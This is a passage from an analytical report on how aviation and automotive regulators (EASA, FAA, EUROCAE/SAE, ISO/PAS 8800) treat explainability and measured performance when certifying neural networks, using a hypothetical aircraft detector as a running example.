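| Activation visualisation | Displays a layer's activations for one picture | Activations have looked different when a network does well and when it does badly |
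| Saliency maps | Show which pixels mattered for one output | Can expose a shortcut, but some do not depend on what the network learned |

Filter visualisation becomes unmanageable in the deeper layers of a network. The first layer works directly on colours, so its filters look like small colour pictures. By the fifth layer of AlexNet there are 384 filters, each 256 channels deep, or 98,304 separate 3 × 3 grids of numbers. Cima and colleagues doubt that looking at all of them would explain how the filters act together.

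Generative methods search for the picture

x* = argmax [ g(x) − R(x) ]

where g is the value to maximise, such as the score for "helicopter", and R is a penalty for pictures that look unnatural. The search often starts from random noise, and different settings can lead to quite different pictures. In one of Daedalean's examples, the aim was to maximise the score for "background" inside a chosen box. The result still contained something like a small helicopter, because other boxes also influenced the search. An assessor who didn't know this could easily have concluded that the network confuses helicopters with background.

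The most direct saliency method in CoDANN II covers part of the picture with a plain rectangle, moves the rectangle around and records how the output changes. In the example, the network's probability for "helicopter" was 1.00 for the original picture, 0.91 with the rectangle in one place and 0.99 with it in another. Because the method changes the picture, it is an intervention and can support a use claim about a region, but it doesn't show which property of the region mattered.

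Concept-level methods barely appear in either document. CoDANN II's chapter on explainability describes TCAV in two sentences, as part of a survey of research groups, and does not assess it. The survey also mentions networks trained to make each filter represent one part of an object. The chapter does not discuss probes or network dissection, and EASA's explainability objectives do not name these methods or CAVs. Cima and colleagues exclude models that are transparent by design because they assume that simpler transparent models could not perform well enough. That probably excludes concept bottleneck models, even though the traffic-sign models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy.

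None of this prevents the company from submitting a TCAV analysis. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA sets objectives without specifying the tools or processes for meeting them. EXP-03 also has no pass mark for an explanation method, such as a minimum score or a maximum error rate. Read literally, the objective calls for methods that satisfy the stated needs, including support for the absence of unintended behaviours. No concept method comes close to showing that absence. Under a looser reading, a company could comply by choosing a method and documenting it well. EASA expects to add objectives or means of compliance as better practices emerge, and until then a lot depends on the judgement of the people reviewing the application.

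The same concept paper's objectives for surrogate models show how EASA could ask for more. Aircraft engineers sometimes replace a detailed physics simulation with a faster surrogate model that approximates its results. Objective SU-01 requires them to establish the original simulation's accuracy so that they can check the surrogate's, and SU-02 requires them to identify and reduce the extra uncertainty that the surrogate introduces. An explanation by local approximation is also a simple model standing in for a complicated one, and a CAV is a one-direction summary of what a layer contains. It would be a small step to require applicants to report how faithfully an explanation reproduces the network's behaviour and how often the method gives the wrong verdict.

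### Why learning assurance comes first

EASA calls learning assurance a prerequisite for explainability, and considers explainability impractical without confidence in a system's performance. Learning assurance consists of planned actions to show that the developer has found and corrected errors in a data-driven learning process. The model must also reach a specified level of performance, generalise to new inputs and cope with disturbances. EASA describes a W-shaped process in which the developer manages the data, trains and checks the model, then installs it on the aircraft's hardware and checks it again. An independent review also covers the data and the learning.

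The order makes sense without any theory of explanation, because a convincing account of how a detector recognises wings is not much use if the detector misses a third of all aircraft. But EASA also writes that explanations will support the objectives of learning assurance, which sounds circular. The two can be compatible if the company first measures performance and then uses explanations to question the assumptions behind the measurement.

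Cima and colleagues go further and treat learning assurance itself as an explanation. They think good data and statistical guarantees amount to a proof of the system's correctness that an expert can follow step by step, and they consider this a stronger explanation than people can give for their own complex decisions. This seems to stretch the word "explanation", because an assessor can learn from a statistical guarantee how often the detector will be wrong, but not whether it relies on wings or sky. EASA also acknowledges that the W-shaped process may not make a neural network's inner design transparent enough.

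The guarantee also assumes that the company sampled its data from the conditions the detector will meet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the detector finds 99% of aircraft against sky and 50% against hillsides. If 2% of the test pictures show hillsides, the measured rate is

0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.50 ≈ 0.98

For a pilot who flies in mountain valleys, where 40% of encounters might be against hillsides, the rate is

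0.60 × 0.99 + 0.40 × 0.50 ≈ 0.79

The test result was correct for the test pictures, but the mistake was to assume that those pictures represented the flights. According to Cima and colleagues, explanations can help here. If a saliency map or a generated picture shows that the network relies on sky, the engineers learn that their description of the operating conditions was incomplete.

Better data is a more reliable remedy for conditions that somebody has thought of. Cima and colleagues mention a story, which they call folklore, about a tank detector that had learned only to tell the time of day. Their data requirements would have prevented this, because pictures with and without tanks must be spread evenly over the times of day. The aircraft company could likewise collect pictures with and without aircraft for each type of background, so that sky no longer predicts an aircraft in the training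 data.

Explanations are most valuable for conditions that nobody has listed. Two of EASA's examples, generated pictures and maximally activating inputs, have an advantage here despite their weaknesses because, unlike TCAV and probes, they don't need a list of concepts.

One of the Daedalean networks identified a traffic cone as a helicopter, a mistake few people would have thought to test for. It had learned from pictures of the R66, a helicopter whose rotor rests on a part with a similar triangular shape. Cima and colleagues present this as the kind of unwanted relationship that explanations can identify. If they are right about the cause, the network made this mistake while relying on the shape of an aircraft, as G3 requires. The company's claim about shape and sky could therefore be true of a detector that still mistakes a traffic cone for a helicopter.

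Cima and colleagues describe using explanations as a form of hypothesis testing. Engineers start by assuming that the network uses its data in a way that does not match the operating conditions, and they need enough evidence to reject that assumption. This puts the burden of proof on the developer. An explanation that reveals no fault is therefore weak evidence unless the method would probably have revealed a fault if one existed. The paper's assessments of the six methods do not report how often each method detects real faults.

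### New rules under the EU's AI Act

The concept papers prepare for binding rules. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, affects aviation indirectly through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation law so that future aviation rules must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations deploying them to interpret their output. This is closer to operational explainability than to an account of what happens inside the network. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed changes to both laws to simplify how the AI rules apply.

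In November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it describes on the proposal's page as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the Act. Unmanned Airspace reported a three-month public consultation. A second proposal would connect these general specifications to the rules for each area of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that EASA planned that proposal for 2026.

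EASA explained the first proposal to the trade press in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. It listed unintended behaviour and transparency among the challenges that the specifications address, and explainability among their main elements. The reason it gave for explainability was that operators have to understand a system's limits and intervene safely. This supports good displays and training, but it doesn't specify what an applicant should submit about a network's internal concepts.

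The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter position than EASA in the same article. It considers "black box" systems unsuitable for use on board aircraft or in air traffic control if people can't understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Taken literally, this would exclude most large neural networks, including any realistic version of the aircraft detector. EASA, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, expects additional safety measures where full insight into a model's logic is not achievable. The two disagree about whether measured performance, within stated limits and with monitoring, can make up for a lack of understanding. Concept methods would have to become much more reliable to satisfy the pilots' condition, but EASA's approach does not depend on that improvement.

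EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. According to EASA's announcement (2026), the draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, which can operate with a remote human or none. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an anonymous essay about the draft's opening chapters, reports that the draft keeps the division between operational and development explainability.

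*EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026) summarised the agency's work for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September. It still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal and listed no second proposal among the agency's recent work. It also suggested questions for authorities to ask applicants. The question about AI assurance covers data, performance, generalisation and robustness, while explanations come under the human role, along with alerts, overrides and training.

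#### Limits on criticality

Each aviation function has a design assurance level, from A (most critical) to E, that determines how rigorously engineers have to develop it. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA's position that it will initially accept only applications with no machine-learning parts at level A or B. A developer also cannot claim a lower level just because the network is one part of a larger system.

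This could exclude the aircraft detector altogether. Cima and colleagues rated the consequences of various failures of a traffic detection system:

| Failure | System that advises a pilot | Fully autonomous system |
|---|---|---|
| Detection stops without warning, no other aircraft on a collision course | Major | Hazardous |
| Detection stops without warning, another aircraft on a collision course | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

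The public version of their report omits the resulting assurance levels. On large aircraft, a hazardous failure normally requires level B and a catastrophic one level A, while the rules for small aircraft can allow lower levels. The company's detector is for small aircraft and only advises the pilot, so it might qualify, though an autonomous version almost certainly would not.

A good concept analysis would not change this limit, which applies whatever evidence the applicant has. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect EASA to revisit it as assurance techniques improve. Proposed Issue 03 may offer another way around the limit. It describes a "net safety benefit" that would lower the required level by one step for AI that demonstrably makes flying safer, though never for the most catastrophic failures. This could bring a traffic detector that would otherwise need level B within the limit, if EASA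 adopts the idea and applies the limit to the reduced level.

The question is practical. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists visual traffic detection among concrete uses of AI in aviation. Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* names it as a likely early approval, after systems that warn pilots of a runway overrun.

### What the aircraft company could file

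If the detector falls within the criticality limit, the company would first include background among the parameters of its ODD, much as it would under AMLAS. It could then organise its explanation evidence around the three goals under EXP-02.

CoDANN II contains an aim for the link between input and output that is very close to G3. When the network correctly detects an aircraft, an explanation should confirm that the aircraft, rather than its surroundings, mostly triggered the detection. The company could edit pictures to place 1,000 aircraft in front of ten types of background and report the detection rate for each type. If the rates all lay between 96% and 98%, for example, that would be good evidence for this aim. TCAV scores for "wing" could add some information about what the network responds to on the aircraft, provided they came with the necessary checks on example pictures, layers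 and random baselines. The edited pictures would still provide most of the evidence.

To address residual bias, the company could report its results separately for each background, distance and type of aircraft. It could also search for unexpected cues with generated pictures or a sparse autoencoder, then test each suspicious cue by editing pictures. If the search found nothing, the company would need the method's miss rate from a trial with planted flaws for that result to count as evidence.

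Because EASA refers to the inference model, a company that analysed the trained network would have to repeat the analysis on the installed version or show that the findings still hold. Engineers often shrink a network before installing it, for example by storing its weights less precisely or removing some of its filters. A unit labelled "wing" in the trained network may no longer exist in the installed one, and a CAV calculated before the change may point in the wrong direction afterwards.

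The analysis software would also come under review. In its conference paper, EASA argues that an AI-based tool should go through qualification if an approved organisation relies on its output for safety-related work without fully checking that output independently. This would presumably apply to probes and sparse autoencoders, since both are trained models. If the company confirms every finding with edited pictures, it has a better case for avoiding qualification.

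The company still would not have proven the absence of unintended behaviours. It could show that ten backgrounds make little difference, that its searches found no other shortcut, and that those searches usually find planted shortcuts. None of this would rule out a mistake like the one with the traffic cone, because there is no limit to the possible unintended behaviours and the analysis covers only some of them. The company could file the evidence as partial support and state which behaviours it had tested.

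The company would then have to rely on other protection for the rest, such as the monitors under EXP-05 to EXP-07 and the pilot's lookout. A monitor can detect haze or poor contrast, but it may not react when the network makes an error on a clear image. The hazard ratings in CoDANN II assume that pilots watch for traffic as carefully with the system as without it. If the company wants credit for that vigilance, it will need evidence from pilots who have used the detector long enough to start trusting it.

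## Certification through measured performance: the joint aviation standard and a US approval

EASA asks applicants for explanations but sets no pass mark for them. European and American engineers are drafting a joint standard for neural networks in aviation that relies much more on measured performance. As far as the public record shows, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took the same approach when it agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small neural network that advises pilots.

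### A standard still in draft

EUROCAE, a European body for aviation equipment standards, and SAE International, an engineering association based in the US, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. The committee wants regulators to accept its draft standard, numbered ED-324 by EUROCAE and ARP6983 by SAE, as a means of compliance, as they accept DO-178C for ordinary software. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) compared several existing documents with the committee's early list of objectives and found that only three covered more than half of the list.

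Committee members outlined Draft 7 of SAE International and EUROCAE's joint standard, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), to the FAA in August 2025. The first issue covers models used in aircraft and air traffic systems, but only those that learn from labelled examples before entering service and stay fixed afterwards. Human factors and information security are out of scope. A developer starts with the usual hazard assessment, and can't use the standard if the result calls for design assurance level (DAL) A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on guidance for those two levels.

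The hypothetical aircraft detector could still qualify. According to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), a catastrophic failure requires level A on a large passenger aircraft but may require only level C on many small general aviation aircraft.

The standard treats the network and the data processing around it as one unit. The developer writes requirements for that unit, manages the data, trains the model and verifies it. The existing software and hardware standards apply to the installed version once the developer has shown that installation preserves the trained model's performance. In the committee's presentation, safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". On this view, a detector that misses 2% of aircraft is safe enough if the system's requirements allow a 2% miss rate.

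The standard's publication has been delayed repeatedly. The committee was working on draft 5B in December 2023, according to SAE Update (2024). *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024), which was based on an interim version, gave the second quarter of 2025 as the expected date for a first public version. SAE's first ballot closed that April with about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE invited more from August to mid-September, according to *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). The committee then planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication in June, but EUROCAE later moved the target to the third quarter. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, due on 31 December. A companion document on use cases, which would show developers how to apply the standard, has been delayed from mid-2026 to June 2027.

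The delay matters for EASA, which already cites the draft in its proposed AI rules. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA worried that the standard would arrive too late to support those rules.

### What happened to explainability

Explainability was one of the problems that led to the standard. The committee's first publication, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), reviewed whether existing standards suit machine learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues list explainability among its concerns, because designers and users may be unable to interpret or justify what a model does. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the certification literature, focusing on robustness and explainability.

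According to public descriptions of the draft, people can't directly understand a trained model's design, and the draft addresses this through better control of data, requirements and performance. None of the process steps described requires the developer to explain the trained model. The full draft, which EUROCAE showed only to registered reviewers, may contain such an objective, but explaining the model evidently isn't central to the method.

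Because ED-324 leaves out human factors, it also lacks the obvious place to cover explanations to pilots. A separate group within the committee is working on human factors. Unless the final text changes, a company that follows ED-324 would probably have to address EASA's explainability objectives separately.

### A cruise-altitude adviser

Collins's Recommended Cruise Level function suggests the best altitude for a flight, using a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needed a lot of computation. The function is rated DAL D because the pilot decides whether to follow its recommendations. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, say the low criticality was deliberate, so that the company and the FAA could work out what evidence a neural network needs without exposing flights to much risk.

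They used an issue paper, a document in which the FAA and an applicant settle a question that existing guidance doesn't cover. Collins began with a white paper on three subjects:

- The network's design, its intended use and the conditions in which it should operate.
- The training data, how the company collected and selected them, and the training procedure.
- Test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy, reliability and the advisory function.

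The FAA then approved issue paper SP06883WI-Q, which records how this kind of evidence can show compliance. It applies to several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum standards for types of equipment. The FAA did not accept the network's small share of a larger program as a reason to relax the assurance requirements.

Explanations do not appear in the published list of evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues introduce the list with the word "including", so Collins may have supplied some, but it's hard to see why the FAA would have needed them. The network replaced an algorithm that already calculated the answer, so engineers could compare the two on as many inputs as they liked. For example, if the network had four numerical inputs and the engineers tried 50 values of each, a computer could manage the resulting 6.25 million cases.

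Nothing similar is possible for the aircraft detector. Even a picture of 8 × 16 pixels, each either black or white, has 2¹²⁸ possible versions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. No older algorithm gives the right answer for every picture, either. The Collins case is good evidence that a neural network can be certified without an account of its internal concepts, but only for an easy kind of network.

### What the FAA wants applicants to measure

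The FAA acknowledges in its July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* that conventional methods assume a designer can explain every aspect of a design, which is not true of a learned network. It still expects its existing rules to be adequate for networks that don't change in service. Those rules require equipment to perform its intended function without introducing an unacceptable hazard, and a company can address both requirements without explaining the network. To compensate for the missing traceability, the FAA suggests new assurance methods and extensive stress testing.

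The FAA mentioned explainability once as a research topic, without setting a date for the work. It set dates for research on black-box validation, numerical methods and unexpected behaviour. It also proposed an industry standard for black-box validation, but only for the "some" learned systems where that approach is adequate.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that ED-324 focuses on how a company develops a model rather than on the finished product. The FAA has described six characteristics that it expects applicants to turn into requirements and support with evidence. The examples below are invented.

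| Characteristic | What it covers | Example for the aircraft detector |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Agreement with the expected output in the data | How well the boxes fit the aircraft |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside and outside the ODD | What the detector does at night, if the ODD is daylight only |
| Expected error | Statistical error in use | Predicted miss rate on new encounters |
| Level of confidence | How good the calculated output is, in statistical terms | A 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
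| Sensitivity | Change in output when the input changes | Change in score after repainting the sky |
| Data completeness | Coverage of all valid inputs | Pictures of every background in the ODD |

The fifth row is the most useful for G3, the goal that the detector's output depends on aircraft shape and not on the sky. Repainting the sky in the detector's input images would count as a sensitivity test, so the company could submit its best evidence for G3 to the FAA without calling it an explanation.

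The second row is less helpful because the FAA uses "unintended behaviour" for outputs outside the ODD. If the ODD includes hillsides, a detector that misses aircraft there because it relies on blue sky has a high error rate, but no unintended behaviour in this sense.

### Three divided by n

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each independent trial. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with such a result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

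(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. This is strong evidence, and it doesn't require a theory of what happens inside the network.

The rule becomes harder to meet as the target gets stricter. On large aircraft, the usual target is one failure per 100,000 flight hours at level C, one per 10 million at level B and one per billion at level A.

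| Target per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 100 aircraft, each flying 500 hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 22 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 6 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 600 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 60,000 years |

A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the test for one in 100,000 would take about 474,000 hours instead of 300,000. For software, aviation normally relies on a rigorous development process instead of requiring such a demonstration, but much of that rigour depends on the traceability that neural networks lack.

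Low failure rates are easier to demonstrate for functions that an aircraft rarely needs. If a small aircraft meets another on a collision course once in 10,000 flight hours, a detector that misses one in ten of those encounters will fail dangerously once in 100,000 hours. The company could show that the miss rate is no higher than one in ten with 29 independent encounters and no misses, or 46 encounters and one miss. A flight-test programme could realistically stage 46 encounters.

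But the trials have to be independent. At 30 frames a second, 300,000 frames make less than three hours of video, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If the frames come from 500 encounters, the limit is closer to 0.6% (3/500) than to 0.001% (3/300,000).

The trials also have to resemble the flights. Suppose the company does collect 300,000 independent trials with no failures, and 2% of them show hillsides. For hillsides alone, n is 6,000 and the limit on the failure rate is one in 2,000. If none of the trials took place at dusk, the test sets no limit on failures at dusk.

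*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a research report for the FAA, gives a good example of how much conditions can matter. It describes small networks that use simulated pictures of a runway to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to it. Each number below is a network's loss, a measure of squared error, so lower is better.

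| Training pictures | Tested in the afternoon | Tested in the morning | Tested under overcast skies | Tested at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Morning | 4.7 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Overcast | 3.9 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 71.1 | 69.6 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The loss combines errors in distance and angle, so it doesn't measure how far off the centreline the aircraft would be. But the afternoon network's loss was about 21 times higher at night, which thousands more daytime tests would not have revealed. Training on all four conditions reduced the problem without removing it.

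Finding this weakness didn't require an explanation method, because someone thought of testing at night. The company could test other known conditions the same way, applying the 3/n rule to each. With ten backgrounds and a target of one miss in 1,000, it would need 30,000 trials. Covering every combination of ten backgrounds, five light levels, four types of weather, five distances and four types of aircraft would take 12 million trials.

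### Harmless parts of a network

The runway system belongs to a different approach to certification, which the FAA is developing with NASA. Instead of following a prescribed process, a developer argues that the product has three "overarching properties":

- Intent: the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the behaviour people want.
- Correctness: the product behaves as defined under foreseeable conditions.
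- Innocuity: any part of the product that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable impact.

Innocuity is close to EASA's "absence of unintended behaviours", and the FAA calls it the largest challenge for AI. An account of a network's internal concepts might seem most useful here, because if engineers could list what each part of a network does, they could look for parts that serve no requirement.

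Paul and colleagues assume that engineers often can't do this. Their report is not FAA policy. Its runway system is hypothetical, and they treat that system as level A to make the exercise demanding. They require the developer to identify every way the network could contribute to an unacceptable outcome, rather than examine the network's parts, and to address each one through a requirement on the network or on the equipment that receives its output. In their example, three cameras feed three perception systems, and the flight management system must announce a failure if all three sets of outputs disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

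This is a sensible workaround, since the aircraft can be safe even if nobody understands the error. But if all three systems run the same network, as the example seems to assume, poor light could push their estimates in the same wrong direction, and the flight management system would have no disagreement to announce.

The argument also depends on a complete list of failures. Paul and colleagues conclude that no part of the network can then have an unacceptable impact, but they acknowledge in a footnote that proving such a list complete is hard. A concept analysis could help by suggesting failures that nobody had thought of, and a developer could use one because Paul and colleagues don't prescribe particular tools for producing the evidence.

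A simpler way to make a network ignore something is to remove it from the input. To keep the runway network small, its creators cropped the sky out of every picture before training. The output can't depend on pixels the network never receives, although the light on the runway still carries some information about the sky. This is far stronger evidence that the network doesn't use those pixels than any probe could provide. The aircraft detector can't be treated the same way, because it needs the sky in its input to find other aircraft.

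### Are explanations necessary?

Certifying functions like the cruise-altitude adviser doesn't seem to require an explanation of how the network works. The FAA's rules concern what equipment does, the Collins network could be compared against a clear standard, and a pilot reviews every recommendation. Requiring an explanation would add cost, and it might weaken the case for certification if an assessor asked for fewer tests because of a plausible but wrong explanation.

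The FAA comes close to extending this view to all neural networks when it writes in the roadmap that no information outside the inputs and outputs can explain the internal dynamics of such a system. This is too strong if taken literally, because researchers can switch off units inside a network and measure the effect on its answers. It is much closer to the truth as a description of what a certifier can currently rely on.

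However, neither the FAA nor the joint committee has extended measured performance to the most critical functions. The FAA started with level D, and the joint committee stops at level C. In 2024, the FAA thought focused research might make harmonised methods for highly critical networks possible in three to five years. These restrictions suggest that measured performance is acceptable today partly because the consequences of being wrong are limited.

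Supporters of explanations can also argue that the failure rates required of critical functions are too low to demonstrate by testing alone. The FAA warns that engineers may be unable to identify a network's anomalous behaviour, which makes it hard to analyse the effects of failures. This is a good argument that certifiers need more than performance tests for critical functions, but it doesn't show that concept-level methods can provide it.

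An explanation could extend testing in two ways, which require very different levels of reliability. The first is to suggest new tests. If a sparse autoencoder reveals a feature that responds to haze, the company can collect hazy pictures and measure the miss rate. This may expose a dangerous fault, and if the lead is false, the company loses only some time.

The second is to justify leaving tests out. If the company could show that neither the weather nor the type of aircraft affects the detector's performance, its 4,000 combinations would shrink to 250, and the 12 million trials to 750,000. But this requires an absence claim, the kind that concept methods support least well. If the claim were wrong, the company would have skipped the tests that could have exposed the mistake.

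## Road vehicle standards and what they accept

ISO/PAS 8800, a specification published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in December 2024, covers AI in the safety-related functions of production road vehicles. The joint aviation standard for neural networks is still a draft and goes only up to design assurance level C. The ISO specification counts explainability among the properties that matter for safety, but developers still have to work out what a particular explanation proves.

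Suppose the company with the aircraft detector adapts its network to detect pedestrians for a self-driving car. Most of the new training pictures show people on pavements, so the company has to argue that detections depend on the person, not the pavement.

### How the standards divide the work

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken chip or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when the system works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation, such as when low sun dazzles a camera. ISO/PAS 8800 extends both to AI. If a memory fault corrupts the pedestrian network's weights, the company follows the rules derived from ISO 26262. If the weights are unchanged since training and the network still misses a person on a snowy road, that is a functional insufficiency, and the rules derived from ISO 21448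 apply.

Some products need only two of the three standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to an AI system that estimates a battery's charge, and leaves out ISO 21448 because the system has no complex sensors. The pedestrian detector uses a camera, so it would need all three.

Relying on the pavement would be a functional insufficiency, and numerical targets are harder to set for functional insufficiencies than for hardware failures. For the most critical functions, ISO 26262 sets a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours, which engineers can check against the known failure rates of components. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) explains in its introduction that AI applications are too varied, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements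 on how to make the remaining risk acceptably low. Developers instead write an assurance argument for each project.

ISO/PAS 8800 is a "publicly available specification", a voluntary document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard. In February 2026, ISO moved it to stage 90.92, which means it is due for revision.

### Explainability in ISO/PAS 8800

*Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) reports that Annex D treats explainability as one of the safety-related properties developers can use to support a claim that an AI system poses no unreasonable risk. The annex offers guidance but sets no requirements. The company could argue that its detector is safer because engineers can find out why it fails, but this would not show that the detector ignores the pavement.

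Explanations can also help during development. An August 2024 draft from ISO listed "attention or saliency maps" and "interpretable latent features" among the safety measures for training, again in an annex of guidance. Latent features are what a network computes between its input and its output, so the second heading is the closest to concept-level methods. The traffic-sign network with a concept bottleneck would be a natural example. TCAV, probes and network dissection do not appear in any of the draft's headings.

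Explanations can also serve as evidence, although ISO/PAS 8800 sets no pass mark for them. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) lists the specification's requirement that verification provide evidence for "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties". Reliance on the pavement would be an unintended property, so the company needs to claim that it is absent, much as it does under EASA's third goal for explanations. Because the requirement is for confidence in absence, it is easier to meet than a requirement for proof.

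Developers who pick saliency maps or latent features from the annex must also argue that their chosen combination of measures is effective. For an explanation method, a good argument would include how often the method finds real faults in similar networks, which a trial with planted flaws measures.

The example assurance case in the 2024 draft also shows where such an argument could go. Its diagram marks "assurance claim points", where the developer attaches a separate argument for trusting an assumption, an inference or an item of evidence. For the aircraft detector, the company could add one to the arrow between G3 and the concept analysis report and give the method's error rates there.

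### Where a pass mark comes from

Hawkins, who also worked on AMLAS, wrote his example for the British Standards Institution (BSI) and belongs to the BSI committee that mirrors ISO's work on the specification. He applies ISO/PAS 8800 to the stop-sign detector from the AMLAS guidance and explains where its numerical requirements come from.

The engineers start with an acceptable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. They then consider how many signs the car will meet, how many frames will show each sign, and how far from the sign the car must start braking. From these figures they derive the 95% detection requirement, and then the network's minimum score. There seems to be no comparable way to calculate a minimum TCAV score or probe accuracy from an acceptable number of missed signs. This may be one reason standards can set thresholds for performance but not for explanations.

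The evidence Hawkins describes concerns data, performance and robustness. The example uses about 52,000 pictures from German roads for a car that will drive in Britain, so the developers remove signs that Britain doesn't use. They also create synthetic pictures of heavy rain because the originals include too few. People outside the development team assemble the verification data. Tests and formal verification together show that the network keeps its required score up to a haze level of 0.5 on the scale used.

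A concept analysis could help at one point in this process, where the developers save time by starting from an autonomous truck's perception network. Hawkins justifies this by the similarity of the driving scenes, but the network may still carry over cues from its earlier training. An analyst could search the truck network for features that respond to roadside posts, for example, then edit the posts out of the new pictures to see whether the detections change.

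### From trigger to hazard

ISO/PAS 8800 describes failures as chains of cause and effect. For the pedestrian detector, a chain might have these links:

1. Snow hides the pavement (the triggering condition).
2. The network relies on seeing a pavement (the functional insufficiency).
3. The network misses a person (the AI error).
4. The car doesn't brake (the hazardous behaviour).

Ordinary tests can establish that snow leads to missed pedestrians, but not why. A concept analysis could suggest that the system relies on pavements to detect pedestrians and that snow hides them. The engineers would then know to test other places without pavements, such as country lanes and car parks.

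Priyadershi and colleagues, who work at the chipmaker NVIDIA, asked which types of explanation could describe such a chain. From ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS they derived 19 criteria covering seven stages of a product's life. They then gave six methods 2 points for each criterion the method's type of output could satisfy, 1 for a partial match and 0 for a failure. For each stage they calculated

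gap = (best score of a causal method − best score of any other method) / (highest possible score)

One of the methods, SHAP, divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs and ranks them. Even an accurate ranking does not show cause and effect. Another method, a structural causal model, is a diagram of causes and effects with equations for their strength. For identifying hazards, the causal model scored 8 out of 8 and the best non-causal method scored 3, a gap of 62.5% of the maximum score. The gap was 50% for both data management and incident investigation. Causal methods had no advantage at the other four stages.

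These scores depend on how one reads the standards. The NVIDIA engineers, who did the scoring themselves, take "cause" in Judea Pearl's sense, which requires evidence from interventions. They acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less. An assessor who took "cause" in the everyday engineering sense might accept a well-reasoned account backed by tests.

They did not score concept-level methods, but the same reasoning applies. A TCAV score links one concept to one output and doesn't describe how snow leads to a missed pedestrian, so it would probably fail the criterion for a directed chain. The company could still build a chain from several experiments. It could add snow to pictures and measure missed pedestrians and the activity of a suspected "pavement" feature. If that activity falls, the company could restore it inside the network and check whether the detections return.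 If they do, that would be good evidence for the second link, provided the feature represents only the pavement.

Output of the right type can still have the wrong content. Priyadershi and colleagues applied seven kinds of disturbance, such as fog, rain and extra brightness, to 1,996 driving clips and examined how they affected the path planned by a model that turns camera images into driving actions. Their preferred type of explanation, a fitted causal model, found a route from disturbance to altered path for only three of the seven, while a simple comparison of disturbed and clean clips showed an effect for all seven. With a less strict statistical threshold, the causal model also found a route for fog, but it still missed motion blur, rain and a blocked sensor.

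They also tried to train a system to identify which disturbance had caused a problem from its later effects. It was right 30.4% of the time, slightly less than the 30.8% it would have scored by always giving the most common answer. This is one test on one driving model, but it suggests that identifying root causes automatically is still very hard.

### An explanation from the middle of a network

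ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions for all industries, comes closest to a verdict on concept-level findings. ISO produced it with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). According to the report, understanding a network's decisions through its middle layers is "not alone sufficient for justifying safe behaviour", because unexplained processes in other layers can invalidate the explanation.

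CAVs, probes and network dissection usually describe one layer at a time, so the objection applies to all of them. It is strongest against presence claims. If the company switches off a feature in a middle layer and runs the rest of the network, the result includes the effect of the later layers. But the earlier layers might still compute a "person" feature partly from the pavement, and switching the feature off wouldn't reveal that.

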